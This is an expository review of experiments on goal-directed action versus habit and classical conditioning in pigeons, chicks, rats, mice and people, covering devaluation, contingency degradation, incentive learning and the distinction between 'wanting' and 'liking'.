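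Grain that happened to follow a chance peck could have strengthened pecking, but this cannot explain the first peck, because no peck had yet been rewarded. Pigeons did not reliably peck in control groups where the grain came before the light, or where the two were unrelated. The light had to come before the grain, as the signal had to come before the food for Pavlov's dogs.

Chance rewards could still have kept the pecking going once it started. Williams and Williams (1969), in *Auto-Maintenance in the Pigeon*, removed that possibility. On each trial, a key lit up for six seconds and then grain came, unless the pigeon pecked the key. A peck turned off the light and cancelled the grain for that trial.

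Ten pigeons had this rule from the beginning. All ten started pecking, and nine of them persisted. Other pigeons had first received grain for pecking, and when the rule changed, they pecked only slightly less and continued for more than 1,000 trials. (Sheffield had already used the same method with salivation. One of his dogs, Vicki, went on salivating through 800 trials in which salivating cancelled the food.)

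Classical conditioning can produce a response that looks purposeful but does not depend on its consequences. These pigeons look as if they are pecking to get the grain, because they peck at the object connected with it and start only after learning that the light means grain is coming. But a bird that chose between pecking and waiting based on what each yields would wait. The pigeon learns what the light predicts, and an innate tendency then makes it approach and peck, regardless of the result. Acting on preferences must therefore involve some other kind of learning.

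Woodruff and Starr (1978), in *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks*, put food and water directly into chicks' mouths from hatching, so the birds had never approached or pecked at either. The chicks still made feeding movements at a lit key that signalled food and drinking movements at one that signalled water. They made neither when the key signalled a mouthful of sand. The chicks could not have learned these movements earlier on food or water and then extended them to the key, as the pigeons might have done after pecking at grain.

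Ordinary training probably benefits from the same process, since a key that delivers grain when pecked also signals grain. In *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006) reproduce the pigeons' persistence with a reinforcement-learning algorithm and note that autoshaping gets pigeons pecking sooner than rewarding them only when they peck. Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist (2020) go further in *A-learning*, concluding that most learned behaviour reflects both classical and instrumental relationships.

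### How insensitive were the pigeons?

In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, Schwartz and Williams gave each pigeon two kinds of trial. Pecking a red key cancelled the grain, while pecking a white key had no effect on it. The white key delivered grain as often as the bird had obtained it from the red one. The pigeons were somewhat sensitive to the red-key rule, but it did not stop them from pecking.

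One reason may be that "pecking" covers two responses. Schwartz and Williams (1972), in *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon*, measured how long each peck lasted. First pecks were short under every procedure. Rewarding short pecks did not make them more frequent, but long pecks did respond to reward. The experimenters suggested that short pecks are part of the pigeon's normal feeding behavior and that long ones depend on their consequences. If so, a simple count of pecks mixes conditioned responses with learned instrumental ones.

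Sanabria and colleagues raised more serious doubts. They found much less persistent pecking when a peck cancelled the grain but left the light on. In the original procedure, a peck also turned the light off at once. Because the light normally went off just before grain arrived, turning it off might have been mildly rewarding in itself. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because pigeons in another experiment kept pecking even though their pecks did not turn off the light.

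In *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014) suggest instead that the two studies happened to use different kinds of pigeon. When a lever signals food, some rats approach the lever and others go to the place where the food will arrive. If pigeons vary in the same way, only those drawn to the signal would keep losing food. A computer model that included this difference produced both results, but they set its values by hand to match the pigeons' general behaviour, so this shows only that the explanation could work.

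They also point out that pigeons unable to stop pecking would switch to a second lit key if pecking that one was harmless. These results suggest that the original experiment exaggerated how helpless pigeons are. The narrower conclusion still stands, because some pigeons kept pecking even though it only ever lost them food.

### Chicks that had to walk away from food

Walking up to food looks even more purposeful than pecking at a light. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, tested this approach behaviour in forty hungry chicks, a few days old. Each was placed in a straight alley with a cup it had learned to eat from, and a tracking device moved the cup in the same direction as the chick. For half the chicks, the cup moved twice as far as they did, so they could reach the food only by walking away from it. If the cup was 8 centimetres away and a chick stepped 2 centimetres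 towards it, the cup would move 4 centimetres and end up 10 centimetres away. If the chick instead walked 8 centimetres in the opposite direction, the cup would move 16 centimetres and catch up with it. For the other twenty chicks, the cup moved half as far as they did, so walking towards it still worked but took longer than if the cup had stayed still.

Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the food each time. Hershberger ran two versions, one in which the cup moved by itself and one in which everything the chick could see moved with it. In the first version, chicks that had to walk away reached the food on 35 per cent of trials, compared with 99 per cent for the comparison chicks. In the second, the figures were 22 and 94 per cent. When Hershberger switched off the device on the last day, all the groups succeeded almost every time, so the chicks had not lost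 interest in food or the ability to walk to it.

In the reversed alley, most of these chicks gave no sign of knowing how their walking affected the cup, so they failed Heyes and Dickinson's belief criterion. This suggests that their ordinary approach to food doesn't depend on such knowledge either. But they were very young, and a hundred trials may have been too few. Hershberger thought a chick intends to make the cup look larger and its muscles automatically do whatever normally achieves this, so the chick can choose what to approach but not how. He did not describe the approach as a conditioned response.

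When only the cup moved, some chicks learned to walk to a piece of glittery tape on the wall that marked where the cup would meet them. But as they improved, they began turning towards the cup too early, which sent it away, and their success rate fell. The best performer was a chick in the version where everything moved. It sidestepped along the alley with its head up, apparently watching the tape above the cup, and lowered its head to eat when the tape was straight ahead. It reached the food on 54 of its last 60 trials. If it lowered its head too soon and saw the cup, it chased the cup away like the others.

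## Experiments that separate goal-directed action from habit, from 1981

By the 1970s, psychologists had several examples of behaviour that looked purposeful but wasn't, such as pigeons pecking a key even when pecking lost them their grain. It was harder to show that an animal acts for an outcome. *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning* (Blaisdell, 2008) describes a 1949 experiment by Tolman and Gleitman that came close. Rats learned to find food at both ends of a T-shaped maze, one dark and one lit. The experimenters then shocked the rats in a dark room elsewhere. Back in the maze, the rats avoided the dark end, although they had never been shocked there.

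The rats may have remembered where each arm led, but a rat that has learned to fear darkness might also back away from a dark place as it gets near, without thinking ahead. A better experiment would change only how much the animal values the outcome.

### Making the food worthless

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson ran such an experiment at Cambridge, using a method that psychologists call **outcome devaluation**. As Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, describe it, it had four steps:

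1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food. They also received another kind of food that came regardless of what they did.
2. The experimenters taught one group an aversion to the food it had earned, and a control group an aversion to the free food.
3. The rats could press the lever again, but pressing no longer produced anything.
4. In a final test with food, the experimenters checked that both groups had learned equally strong aversions.

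In the third step, rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than rats with an aversion to the free food. The aversion came from pairing the food with injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005, *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*).

Both groups had been ill and had come to dislike a food, so a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference between them. In a second version, the two foods alternated within each session, so the box was equally associated with both. This makes it unlikely that the rats had just come to dislike the box.

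The test has to be unrewarded because a rat with only a habit would also stop pressing if the lever delivered food that disgusted it. By Thorndike's law of effect, each disgusting pellet would weaken the link between the lever and the press. When no food comes, the rat can't learn during the test that pressing now leads to something bad. To press less because the food disgusts it, the rat has to combine two things it learned separately, that pressing produces this food and that this food is disgusting. All the rats press less as the test goes on because pressing gets them nothing, so the experimenters compare the groups.

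In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1*, rats that had been put off their food reward pressed a lever as much as rats that had not, when pressing delivered no food. When pressing delivered the food again, the rats that had been put off it and had received only a saline injection pressed less. A researcher who had run only this second test might have concluded that these rats had been pressing for the food all along.

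If a rat presses less in an unrewarded test after its food has been devalued, its knowledge of the food must have been contributing to the pressing. If it keeps pressing, it may have a habit, or the devaluation may have failed. In the amphetamine experiment, the rats that had been put off the food kept pressing but visited the food cup less, so the devaluation had worked.

The cup visits also show that devaluation can't by itself distinguish an action from a conditioned response, though it can distinguish an action from a habit. Going to the place where food arrives can be a conditioned response, yet the visits fell when the food lost its value. Likewise, a lever that signals sugar might attract a rat less once the rat dislikes sugar.

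### Choosing between two foods

Colwill and Rescorla made the test more specific in 1985. Their rats could press a lever or pull a chain, and one action earned sugar solution while the other earned food pellets. The experimenters then paired one food with a mild toxin. According to Blaisdell, the rats cut back on the action that had earned that food, but not on the other. They must have learned which action earned which food, because if they had learned only that both actions led to something good, they could not have known which one to cut back on.

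Free access to a reward can produce the same effect without illness. In 1998, Balleine and Dickinson trained rats to press one lever for a salty solution and another for a lemon-flavoured one, then let them drink one of the solutions freely for an hour. In an unrewarded test straight afterwards, the rats pressed less on the lever that had earned that flavour.

These choices come close to the standard for a preference. The rats had two outcomes available, and their choice of action changed when their ranking of the outcomes changed. A difference in habit strength can't explain this, because the experimenters changed the value of the food after training, when both habits were already in place. (In many such experiments, rats pressed less for a devalued food only after they had tasted it again.)

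### Changing what the action does

To find out whether an animal knows what its action does, an experimenter can leave the food alone and change its connection with the action. Liljeholm (2021), in *Agency and goal-directed choice*, gives the usual measure of that connection:

ΔP = P(reward if the animal acts) − P(reward if it does not)

Lynn Hammond used this measure with thirsty rats in 1980. At first, a rat had a 5 per cent chance of getting water in each second when it pressed a lever and no chance when it did not, so ΔP was 0.05. Hammond then gave the rats the same 5 per cent chance in seconds when they did not press. This brought ΔP to zero, and the rats pressed much less. This procedure is called **contingency degradation**. Each press was as likely to bring water as before, so a theory in which reward simply strengthens the preceding response does not directly predict the drop.

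Such a theory can still explain this result, because free water also rewards whatever the rat does when it isn't pressing, such as sniffing at the cup, and these responses could replace pressing. Later experimenters therefore trained rats to perform two actions for two different rewards, then gave only one of the rewards for free. Either free reward should strengthen sniffing and so reduce both actions, but the rats mainly gave up the action that earned the reward they were now getting for free.

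An omission procedure makes ΔP negative, because acting cancels the reward. The pigeons that lost grain by pecking were on this procedure. Blaisdell describes another example from Holland (1979), in which a tone signalled food, but approaching the food cup during the tone cancelled the food. The rats learned to approach the cup anyway.

In the **two-way test**, usually called the bidirectional test, the experimenter rewards the same kind of movement in opposite directions. In 1932, Grindley sounded a buzzer and gave guinea pigs a bite of carrot if they turned their heads the correct way, which was left for some and right for others. They learned to turn whichever way earned the carrot. The buzzer signalled carrot for both groups, so if the head turn had been a conditioned response to the buzzer, all the animals should have turned the same way. Hershberger's chicks faced a similar problem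 when they had to walk away from food to reach it, and most failed.

Guinea pigs could pass Grindley's two-way test by habit alone, since carrot could strengthen a left turn as easily as a right turn. In 1996, Dickinson and three colleagues therefore combined the test with devaluation. Their rats could push a hanging pole one way for one food and the other way for another. When the rats had eaten their fill of one food, they pushed less in the direction that had earned it. Because both foods came from pushing the same pole, the rats could not simply have been avoiding an object they connected with the devalued food.

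Taken together, these results are hard to explain without goal-directed action. A sceptic could suggest that the rats were drawn to the place where the pole had been when a particular food arrived, but would then need a different explanation for each of the other experiments.

### A standard for belief and desire

Heyes and Dickinson drew on this kind of evidence in proposing their belief and desire criteria in 1990. Contingency degradation tests the belief and devaluation tests the desire. An act that fails either test may still be useful to the animal, but we have no grounds for saying the animal did it for a reason.

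Philosophers have a similar theory, called the standard story of action. Liljeholm describes a person whose arm moves towards an object on a desk. The movement is an action if the person wants their hand next to the object, believes the movement will put it there, and moves because of that desire and belief. A well-known objection is that a desire and a belief can cause a movement in the wrong way, for example by unnerving someone so much that they make the intended movement as an involuntary spasm. Heyes and Dickinson require the belief and the desire to combine rationally, which would exclude the spasm, but an experimenter who saw only the movement might not notice the difference.

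Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that an animal might fail these tests and still have beliefs. Hershberger's chicks did reach the food on some trials, so a chick might still believe, reasonably but wrongly, that walking towards the cup works. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, replied with one pigeon's record on an omission procedure. The bird began by pecking on every trial, so it received no grain. The light then stopped predicting grain, and the pecking died away. This brought the grain back, so the light predicted it again and the bird started pecking again. It went through this cycle twice in forty trials.

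Getting grain without pecking made the bird start pecking again. If the bird had believed that pecking produced grain, this should have weakened the belief. The result is strong evidence against a rational belief in that bird, but weaker evidence about the chicks, whose approach to food might not have followed the same cycle.

Allen and Bekoff also wanted researchers to give more weight to an animal's evolutionary history and natural surroundings. Heyes and Dickinson replied that evolution can make behaviour look rational even when the individual animal does no reasoning. In natural conditions, approaching food works whether or not the animal knows why. The two possibilities lead to different behaviour only in an unnatural arrangement, where approaching the food drives it away.

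Liljeholm raises a different problem, which is that the value of an action doesn't show how much control an animal has. Suppose a rat is equally hungry and thirsty, and one lever gives food while the other gives water. It might value both levers equally, just as it would if both gave an equal mix of food and water. But it can choose food when it is hungry and water when it is thirsty only if the levers give different outcomes. This is also why Colwill and Rescorla needed two actions with different outcomes. If both had earned the same food, even a rational rat would have had no reason to favour either after that food was devalued.

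### Dretske on why instinct is not action for reasons

The philosopher Fred Dretske offered a different standard in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). He asked how the meaning of an inner state could affect what an animal does. A soprano's high note can shatter a glass, but the glass would break even if the words she sang meant nothing. An inner state might likewise move the muscles without its meaning having any effect.

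Dretske thought that learning solves this problem. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates his account with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Three things have to be true:

- Some state of the bird's visual system is correlated with red pellets.
- The bird learns to peck when it is in that state.
- It learns this partly because of the correlation. Pecking in that state brought food because red pellets were usually there, and this is why the state came to cause pecking.

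The state therefore causes pecking partly because of what it indicates, and Dretske was willing to call it a belief that a red pellet is present.

Dretske did not think instinct met these conditions. One of his examples was a moth that turns away when it hears a bat. A state of the moth's nervous system indicates a bat and makes the moth turn, but the moth's genes linked that state to turning before the moth ever met a bat. Natural selection explains why so many moths have this wiring, but according to Dretske it doesn't explain why the state makes this particular moth turn. The moth would turn just the same if bats had died out the day before it hatched, so in his view the fact that the state indicates a bat doesn't explain the turning.

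More flexible innate behaviour is a harder case. When a predator comes near their nest, plovers drag a wing as if it were broken, which tends to lure the predator away. The biologist Carolyn Ristau found that they watch the intruder and often move closer again if it doesn't follow. A young plover that did all this without having learned any of it would be adjusting to its effect on the intruder, but on Dretske's account it would not be acting for a reason.

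The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that evolution or a designer might serve the same function as learning. One reply is that without a learning requirement, far too many things would count as agents. A thermostat has a state that indicates cold and turns on the heating. The scarlet gilia, a plant that Dretske discussed, changes the colour of its flowers at the height of summer, so it must have a state that indicates the season. Butlin finds this reply simple but unsatisfying, and suggests adding that an agent must have some independence from the information that went into its original form. The plover's flexibility, by contrast, is inborn. The bird may have inherited, rather than learned, a rule to continue if the predator follows and to go back if it doesn't.

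This reply is consistent, but it makes acting for reasons depend on an animal's past. Two plovers with identical brains would behave identically in every future test, yet only the one whose wiring came from learning would be acting for reasons. Dretske's three conditions are also too weak to separate goal-directed action from habit, because Thorndike's cats could meet all three with a pure habit of clawing the loop.

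The experimental standard gives a better reason to think that learning matters. A thermostat keeps switching on after someone disconnects the boiler, so it fails the belief criterion regardless of how it came to work that way. An experimenter could test the plover by having an intruder walk towards the nest whenever the bird dragged its wing, and away whenever it stopped. To pass, the bird would have to learn that its display now had the opposite effect. Even an animal born with an action can pass such a test only by learning what the action does.

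### Too much training

Adams found in 1982 that rats can lose their sensitivity to devaluation with more training. Rats trained for 100 rewarded presses pressed less once illness had put them off the food. Rats trained for 500 pressed about as much as rats that still liked it. This suggested that rats begin by pressing for the food and that enough repetition turns the action into a habit. The simpler kind of control came later here, which is surprising if you expect purposeful action to develop out of simpler responses.

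More training does not always have this effect. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that rats trained to press a lever for alcohol still pressed less if they drank alcohol beforehand, whether they had trained for 50 sessions or at least 100. Some rats became less sensitive to drinking beforehand, while others became more sensitive or stayed about the same.

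The difference may come from the reward schedule. These rats were on a ratio schedule, in which a reward comes after a certain number of presses on average, so pressing twice as fast earns about twice as many rewards. On an interval schedule, a reward becomes available after some time has passed, and the next press collects it. A rat that already presses steadily gains little by pressing faster, so it has less experience of its pressing affecting how many rewards it gets. Rats on interval schedules tend to form habits more readily.

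### People who would not form habits

Tricomi and colleagues reported a similar change in people in 2009. Their participants pressed keys for two snacks, then ate one of them until they no longer wanted it. After one day of training, they pressed less for that snack, but after three days they kept pressing. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) reports that three later studies did not find this difference. In two of them, most people did not adjust their pressing after either amount of training, and the researchers concluded that the task produced habits so effectively that one day was enough.

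Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that these people still wanted the snack, since they could save it for later, or may have been pressing out of boredom. The researchers used money instead, so that after devaluation one of the outcomes meant a loss. They tested 107 students after one or three days of training. The amount of training again made no difference, but this time most people stopped pressing for the devalued outcome. The devaluation tended to have been less effective for those who continued, and some of them had misunderstood the instructions. A reanalysis of the two earlier studies also linked continued pressing to less effective devaluation.

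This seriously weakens the case for calling those earlier participants habitual. It doesn't rule out that they had habits, because the prospect of losing money might have made people concentrate harder and override a habit. The researchers had also predicted a single goal-directed group, but their analysis found two groups.

Contingency degradation has not been any better at detecting habits in people. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025), students saw a shape on a screen and could press a key once a second. During training, a press had a 60 per cent chance of earning coins, and not pressing earned nothing. Each student trained for 24 two-minute blocks with one shape and six with another. In the test, a press still had a 60 per cent chance of earning coins, but not pressing had a 90 per cent chance, so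 ΔP fell from 0.6 to −0.3.

In the first experiment, with fifty students, the rate of pressing fell from 0.90 to 0.38 presses a second for the heavily trained shape and from 0.88 to 0.36 for the other shape. The extra training did not make pressing more persistent, and it had no detectable effect in two further experiments. But 24 blocks is less than an hour of practice, and the students had been told that coins could come without a press. The experiments show that this test does not easily detect habits in people, but people may still form them.

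People may form habits in these experiments but have time to overrule them. Hardwick and colleagues taught people which key went with which picture, then changed some of the pairings. When people had to respond very quickly, they often pressed the old key, and more training made this more common. With more time, they usually pressed the correct one. This test doesn't change the value of any outcome, so it may not measure the same thing as devaluation. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (2026), Rafei, Suddell and colleagues gave people 1,440 training trials over six days, then tested some with devaluation and others with changed pairings, both under time pressure. The two tests gave different results. Rafei and colleagues also note that someone can fail a devaluation test because a habit is strong or because their goal-directed control is weak, and the test can't distinguish the two.

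### A clear separation in mice

The tests work much better in mice. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) held each mouse's head still, which allows recording from the same brain cells over many days. The mice pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink on an interval schedule that rewarded a press about every thirty seconds. One group trained on this schedule for two days and the other for seven.

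Each mouse was tested once after 45 minutes of access to the flavour it had earned and once after 45 minutes of access to the other flavour, to control for how full it was. The mice with two days of training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had earned, while those with seven days pressed about as much after either. In an omission test, the drink came every twenty seconds unless the mouse pressed the lever, which restarted the wait. The mice with more training pressed more and so got fewer drinks. They also pressed more the next day, when no drinks came.

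The longer-trained mice had probably tired of the flavour they had just drunk, even though their behaviour was insensitive to devaluation. Manusky and colleagues confirmed that drinking one flavour makes mice prefer the other, but in eight separate mice, which drank for 90 minutes. In a further experiment, they temporarily silenced cells in the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region that habits depend on, and mice with seven days of training became sensitive to devaluation and omission again. Silencing these cells is very unlikely to have taught the mice which flavour they had just drunk, so the devaluation had probably worked, and the mice could still use what they knew about the lever once the habit was suppressed.

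## How hunger and thirst come to guide goal-directed action, from 1991

The devaluation experiments showed that lever pressing can depend on how much a rat values the food it earns. They did not show how the rat comes to value the food, or how that value changes with the rat's bodily needs. When an action is goal-directed, hunger usually makes a rat work harder for a particular food only if the rat has already eaten that food while hungry.

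The lecture notes *Preference vs Aversion* illustrate this with an experience of Dickinson's. He ate watermelon for the first time, then drank red wine and became mildly ill. The next day he was thirsty and walked back to the melon stall. The sight of the slices put him off, and when he managed a bite, he disliked it. It's strange that he set out for the stall if he already had the aversion, but it's also strange that a harmless bite of melon would give him one if he didn't. One explanation is that the illness had changed how he would react to melon but not how much he expected to enjoy it, and he went to the stall because of that expectation.

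### Tasting the food again

Balleine and Dickinson tested this idea on rats in 1991. According to the lecture slides *Two Kinds of Motivational State*, the rats first pressed a lever for sugar solution. Those that became ill immediately afterwards developed an aversion to the sugar, while those that became ill after a delay did not. Before the test, half of each group tasted the sugar again and the other half had only water.

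In the unrewarded test, rats that had acquired an aversion to the sugar pressed less only if they had tasted it again. Rats with the aversion that had been given only water kept pressing for a drink that would have disgusted them. Many devaluation experiments hide this effect because they pair the food with illness several times, so the rat tastes the food again after the first illness.

Tolman argued in 1949 that animals must learn what a reward is worth by consuming it in the relevant bodily state. Dickinson and Dawson named this process **incentive learning** in 1988.

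### Hunger, fullness and thirst

An aversion is learned, so a drive might still affect behaviour more directly. Balleine tested this in 1992 by changing how hungry rats were after training. In one experiment, described by Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999) in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, well-fed rats learned to press a lever for a food that was new to them. When Balleine then made them hungry, they pressed no faster. Rats that had eaten the new food while hungry, before the test, did press faster.

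*Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) reports a similar result for the opposite change, from hungry to well fed. Hungry rats learned to press for food pellets, and half of them had previously eaten the pellets when not hungry. Balleine then let some rats eat freely at home and kept the others hungry. The well-fed rats that had only eaten the pellets when hungry pressed as much as the hungry rats, but those that had also eaten them when full pressed less.

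Hull's theory predicts instead that a well-fed rat should press less straight away, whatever it has eaten before.

Dickinson and Dawson had already found a more specific effect by switching rats from hunger to thirst. While hungry, the rats could press a lever or pull a chain. One action earned sugar solution and the other earned dry food pellets. The rats were then made thirsty. Sugar solution relieves thirst and dry pellets don't, so the rats should have favoured the action that earned the solution if they knew what each action earned and valued it by their current need. They did so only if they had previously consumed both rewards while thirsty. A general increase in drive can't explain this preference, because it would have made the rats perform both actions more.

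The rule has at least one exception. Thirsty rats were trained to earn sugar solution with one action and salt water with another. When they were later hungry, they favoured the sugar action, apparently without having to learn the sugar's value in that state. Thirsty rats tend to eat less dry food, so perhaps these rats had been slightly hungry during training and had learned the value of sugar then.

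Lopez and colleagues tested whether incentive learning occurs when only the degree of thirst changes. They let 32 rats try a flavoured drink, either when thirsty or when not, and then trained all of them to press for it while thirsty. The table shows presses in an unrewarded test as a percentage of presses in the last training session.

| State when the rats first tried the drink | State in the test | Presses |
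|---|---|---|
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |

Only the first group differed reliably from the rest. The groups were small, and the figure of 107 per cent was not reliably higher than those for the thirsty rats. When the lever delivered the drink again, the non-thirsty rats pressed less, relative to their training, than the thirsty ones. The drink was therefore less rewarding to them, although half of them had not shown this in the unrewarded test.

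In a second experiment, rats tried one drink when thirsty and another when not, then learned to earn each with a different action. When tested without thirst, they performed the action that had earned the drink they had tried when not thirsty less often. So they were using their knowledge of which action produced which drink. Lopez and Paredes-Olay found the same pattern when they increased rats' thirst instead of reducing it.

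In these experiments, the rats tried the drink before they had learned to press for it. A rat could learn that the drink was worth little when it wasn't thirsty, spend several days earning the drink while thirsty, and then use the earlier value once it was no longer thirsty. It must have stored more than one value for the same drink, and whether it was thirsty must have determined which one it used.

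This may also matter for the study of habits. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, rats learned to press a lever for food pellets when hungry and then ate the pellets when full. This made them press less, but after long training the effect was hard to detect until the rats had eaten more of the pellets when full. The long training seems to have mattered because the rats had eaten so many pellets when hungry, not because they had pressed the lever so often. Some rats that appear to have formed a habit may therefore still be pressing to get the food, because the value they learned to place on it when hungry takes a lot of new experience to change.

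### What young rats have to learn about their needs

Adult rats know how to find food and water, and only have to learn what a particular item is worth. Very young rats seem to know less at first. Burton and Balleine cite a 1964 study by Moll, in which young rats that went without food for the first time ate too little to make up for what they had missed, or even to meet their ordinary needs. They ate more with time and further meals.

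Changizi and colleagues reported in 2002 that hungry rat pups look for food only if they have eaten while hungry before, and that the same is true of thirst and water. In *The Acquisition of an Appetite*, newly weaned rats did not seek water when they were dehydrated, although their bodies had been sensitive to dehydration since soon after birth. Rats protected from early dehydration took longer to start seeking water. A single experience of water while dehydrated was enough to establish the response.

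These rats had the reflexes for drinking. According to a project description on Grantome, a database of research grants, rats can lick, lap and swallow from birth, and dehydrated newborns readily swallow liquid put into their mouths. A dehydrated young rat therefore needs water and can make the movements for drinking it, but it has to learn to go and look for it. Ordinarily it would probably learn this soon after weaning, so its search for water would look like an instinct to anyone who first watched it later.

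Even the feeling of having drunk enough seems to depend on learning. Drinking quenches thirst long before the body has absorbed the water. In *A learned oral signal drives long-lasting thirst satiation*, Liu, Namkung and colleagues (2026) studied sham drinking, in which an animal drinks but does not rehydrate. Brain cells that promote thirst still became less active, in proportion to how much water the animal drank, and stayed that way for tens of minutes. This required water to pass through the mouth; licking or swallowing alone was not enough. The effect faded after repeated sham drinking, so Liu and colleagues concluded that the brain learns to predict from water in the mouth that the body will soon rehydrate.

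### Burton and Balleine's chain from need to choice

Burton and Balleine propose a series of processes that could connect a bodily need to a choice between actions. In a hungry rat that presses a lever for sugar, the processes would occur in the following order.

1. **Bodily need.** The rat's body runs short of nutrients. Signals from the body increase arousal in the brainstem and reach the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain.
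2. **Central motivational state.** These signals affect a brain state that is tuned to nutrients, making the rat more sensitive to them. Burton and Balleine think there are separate states for other things that matter to the animal, including fluid and threat.
3. **Evaluation of tastes.** The rat tastes sugar and its body detects nutrients, so it comes to associate the taste with the nutrient state. This is what Pavlov's puppies lacked when they saw meat for the first time and did not salivate.
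4. **Classical conditioning.** Other events can now signal the sugar. The click of the pump makes the rat lick or approach.
5. **Felt response.** When the rat drinks the sugar, the motivational state produces an emotional response, which is more positive if the rat is hungry.
6. **Stored value.** The rat associates the sugar with that emotional response. This is incentive learning.
7. **Choice of action.** The rat combines the stored value with its knowledge that pressing the lever produces sugar, and presses.

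Some of the evidence for the third link comes from experiments in which researchers delivered nutrients straight into the stomachs of hungry rats while the rats tasted a flavour. These rats were later more willing to drink that flavour than rats that had received the flavour and the nutrients separately. They also made more of the mouth movements that go with eating, but only if they were hungry.

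Signals for different rewards also seem to rely on some of the same brain processes. Ganesan and Pearce taught rats that one signal meant water. They then presented this signal together with a new one, followed by food, and the rats learned less about the new signal than they otherwise would have. If the brain had treated food and water as entirely unrelated, learning about water should not have interfered with learning about food. Burton and Balleine infer that both activate a common system for pleasant events, which produces general responses such as approach.

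Burton and Balleine do not present the chain as a strict sequence. Animals can learn that one unimportant event predicts another when no biological need is involved. Habits also do not depend on the chain's later steps. In this account, the system for pleasant events sends a signal that strengthens habits, and this requires no emotional response or stored value. Burton and Balleine add that changes in drive affect habits directly, so Hull's formula may describe habits better than it describes goal-directed actions.

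### Tasting sugar without learning its value

Baltz, Yalcinbas and colleagues (2018), in *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making*, separated the fifth and sixth links in mice, although an animal that enjoys sugar more would seem bound to value it more. Pressing a left lever gave the mice access to a right lever, and one press on the right lever delivered sugar solution. During training, the mice had gone only two hours without food. The experimenters then kept some of them without food for sixteen hours and gave them free sugar solution for an hour, in about thirty deliveries. The next day, the experimenters measured how often the mice pressed the left lever when it earned nothing.

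The hungrier mice had licked more at the free sugar, and they pressed faster in the test than they had in training. In a follow-up, mice that drank the sugar somewhere else sped up about as much as mice that drank it in the box, but mice that spent the hour in the box without sugar did not speed up. The opposite change, from sixteen hours without food to two, made mice press less. The evidence was strong for the decrease but borderline for the increase in the first experiment, though the follow-up supported the increase.

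Baltz and colleagues then reduced activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, while mice drank the sugar at their new level of hunger. The mice still adjusted their licking to how hungry they were, but they did not adjust their pressing the next day. Switching off orbitofrontal cells only while a mouse was drinking also disrupted the learning. So sugar can become more attractive to a mouse as it drinks, without the mouse storing a new value that it can act on later.

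Another brain area, the insular cortex, which is involved in taste, may help an animal remember a food's value. *The effect of lesions of the insular cortex on instrumental conditioning* (2000) reports that rats with damage to this area learned to press a lever and pull a chain normally. After eating their fill of one food, however, they adjusted their actions less than healthy rats did when tested without food. They adjusted normally when the food was present, so they seem to have had difficulty recalling its value when they could not taste it.

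### Rats that approached a cue for disgusting salt

Some learned responses change as soon as the body's needs change. Robinson and Berridge (2013) give a dramatic example in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*. They delivered liquids through tubes directly into the mouths of twelve rats. A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and then a solution about three times as salty as seawater flowed into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall signalled sugar solution, and a third lever signalled nothing. The rats could not affect what they received, so this was classical conditioning.

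The rats soon learned to nibble the sugar lever and turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall. After at least fifty pairings, Robinson and Berridge gave them injections that mimic a severe salt shortage, a state they had never experienced. The next day the levers appeared without any liquid.

The rats had only ever found the salt solution disgusting. Yet the first time the salt lever came out that day, they went to it, sniffed it, grasped it and nibbled it. They pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. One rat went to the slot before the lever appeared.

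The rats' behaviour towards the other two levers did not change, so the injections had not simply made them more excitable. Later that day, when the salt solution flowed again, they mostly made the mouth movements that rats make to pleasant tastes. Several days later, when their salt levels had recovered, the salt lever attracted them much less, although they had not tasted the solution since the day they were short of salt. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that experience with the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to find a metal lever attractive, but that would not explain why the rats approached the salt lever and ignored the one that signalled nothing.

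This ability could be useful in the wild, because an animal short of salt for the first time can't safely wait until it happens to taste some. Robinson and Berridge mention reports that Kenyan elephants follow the smell of volcanic smoke to caves where they have previously chewed salty rock.

### "Wanting" and "liking"

Robinson and Berridge explain the result by distinguishing two parts of reward. In *Dissecting components of reward*, Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge (2009) use **"liking"** for the pleasurable impact of a reward and **"wanting"**, or incentive salience, for the motivational pull of a reward or its cue. They use quotation marks because neither word has quite its everyday meaning. A rat that "wants" a lever is drawn to it, but need not expect that approaching it will lead to anything. "Wanting" is therefore not the desire that Heyes and Dickinson required for goal-directed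 action.

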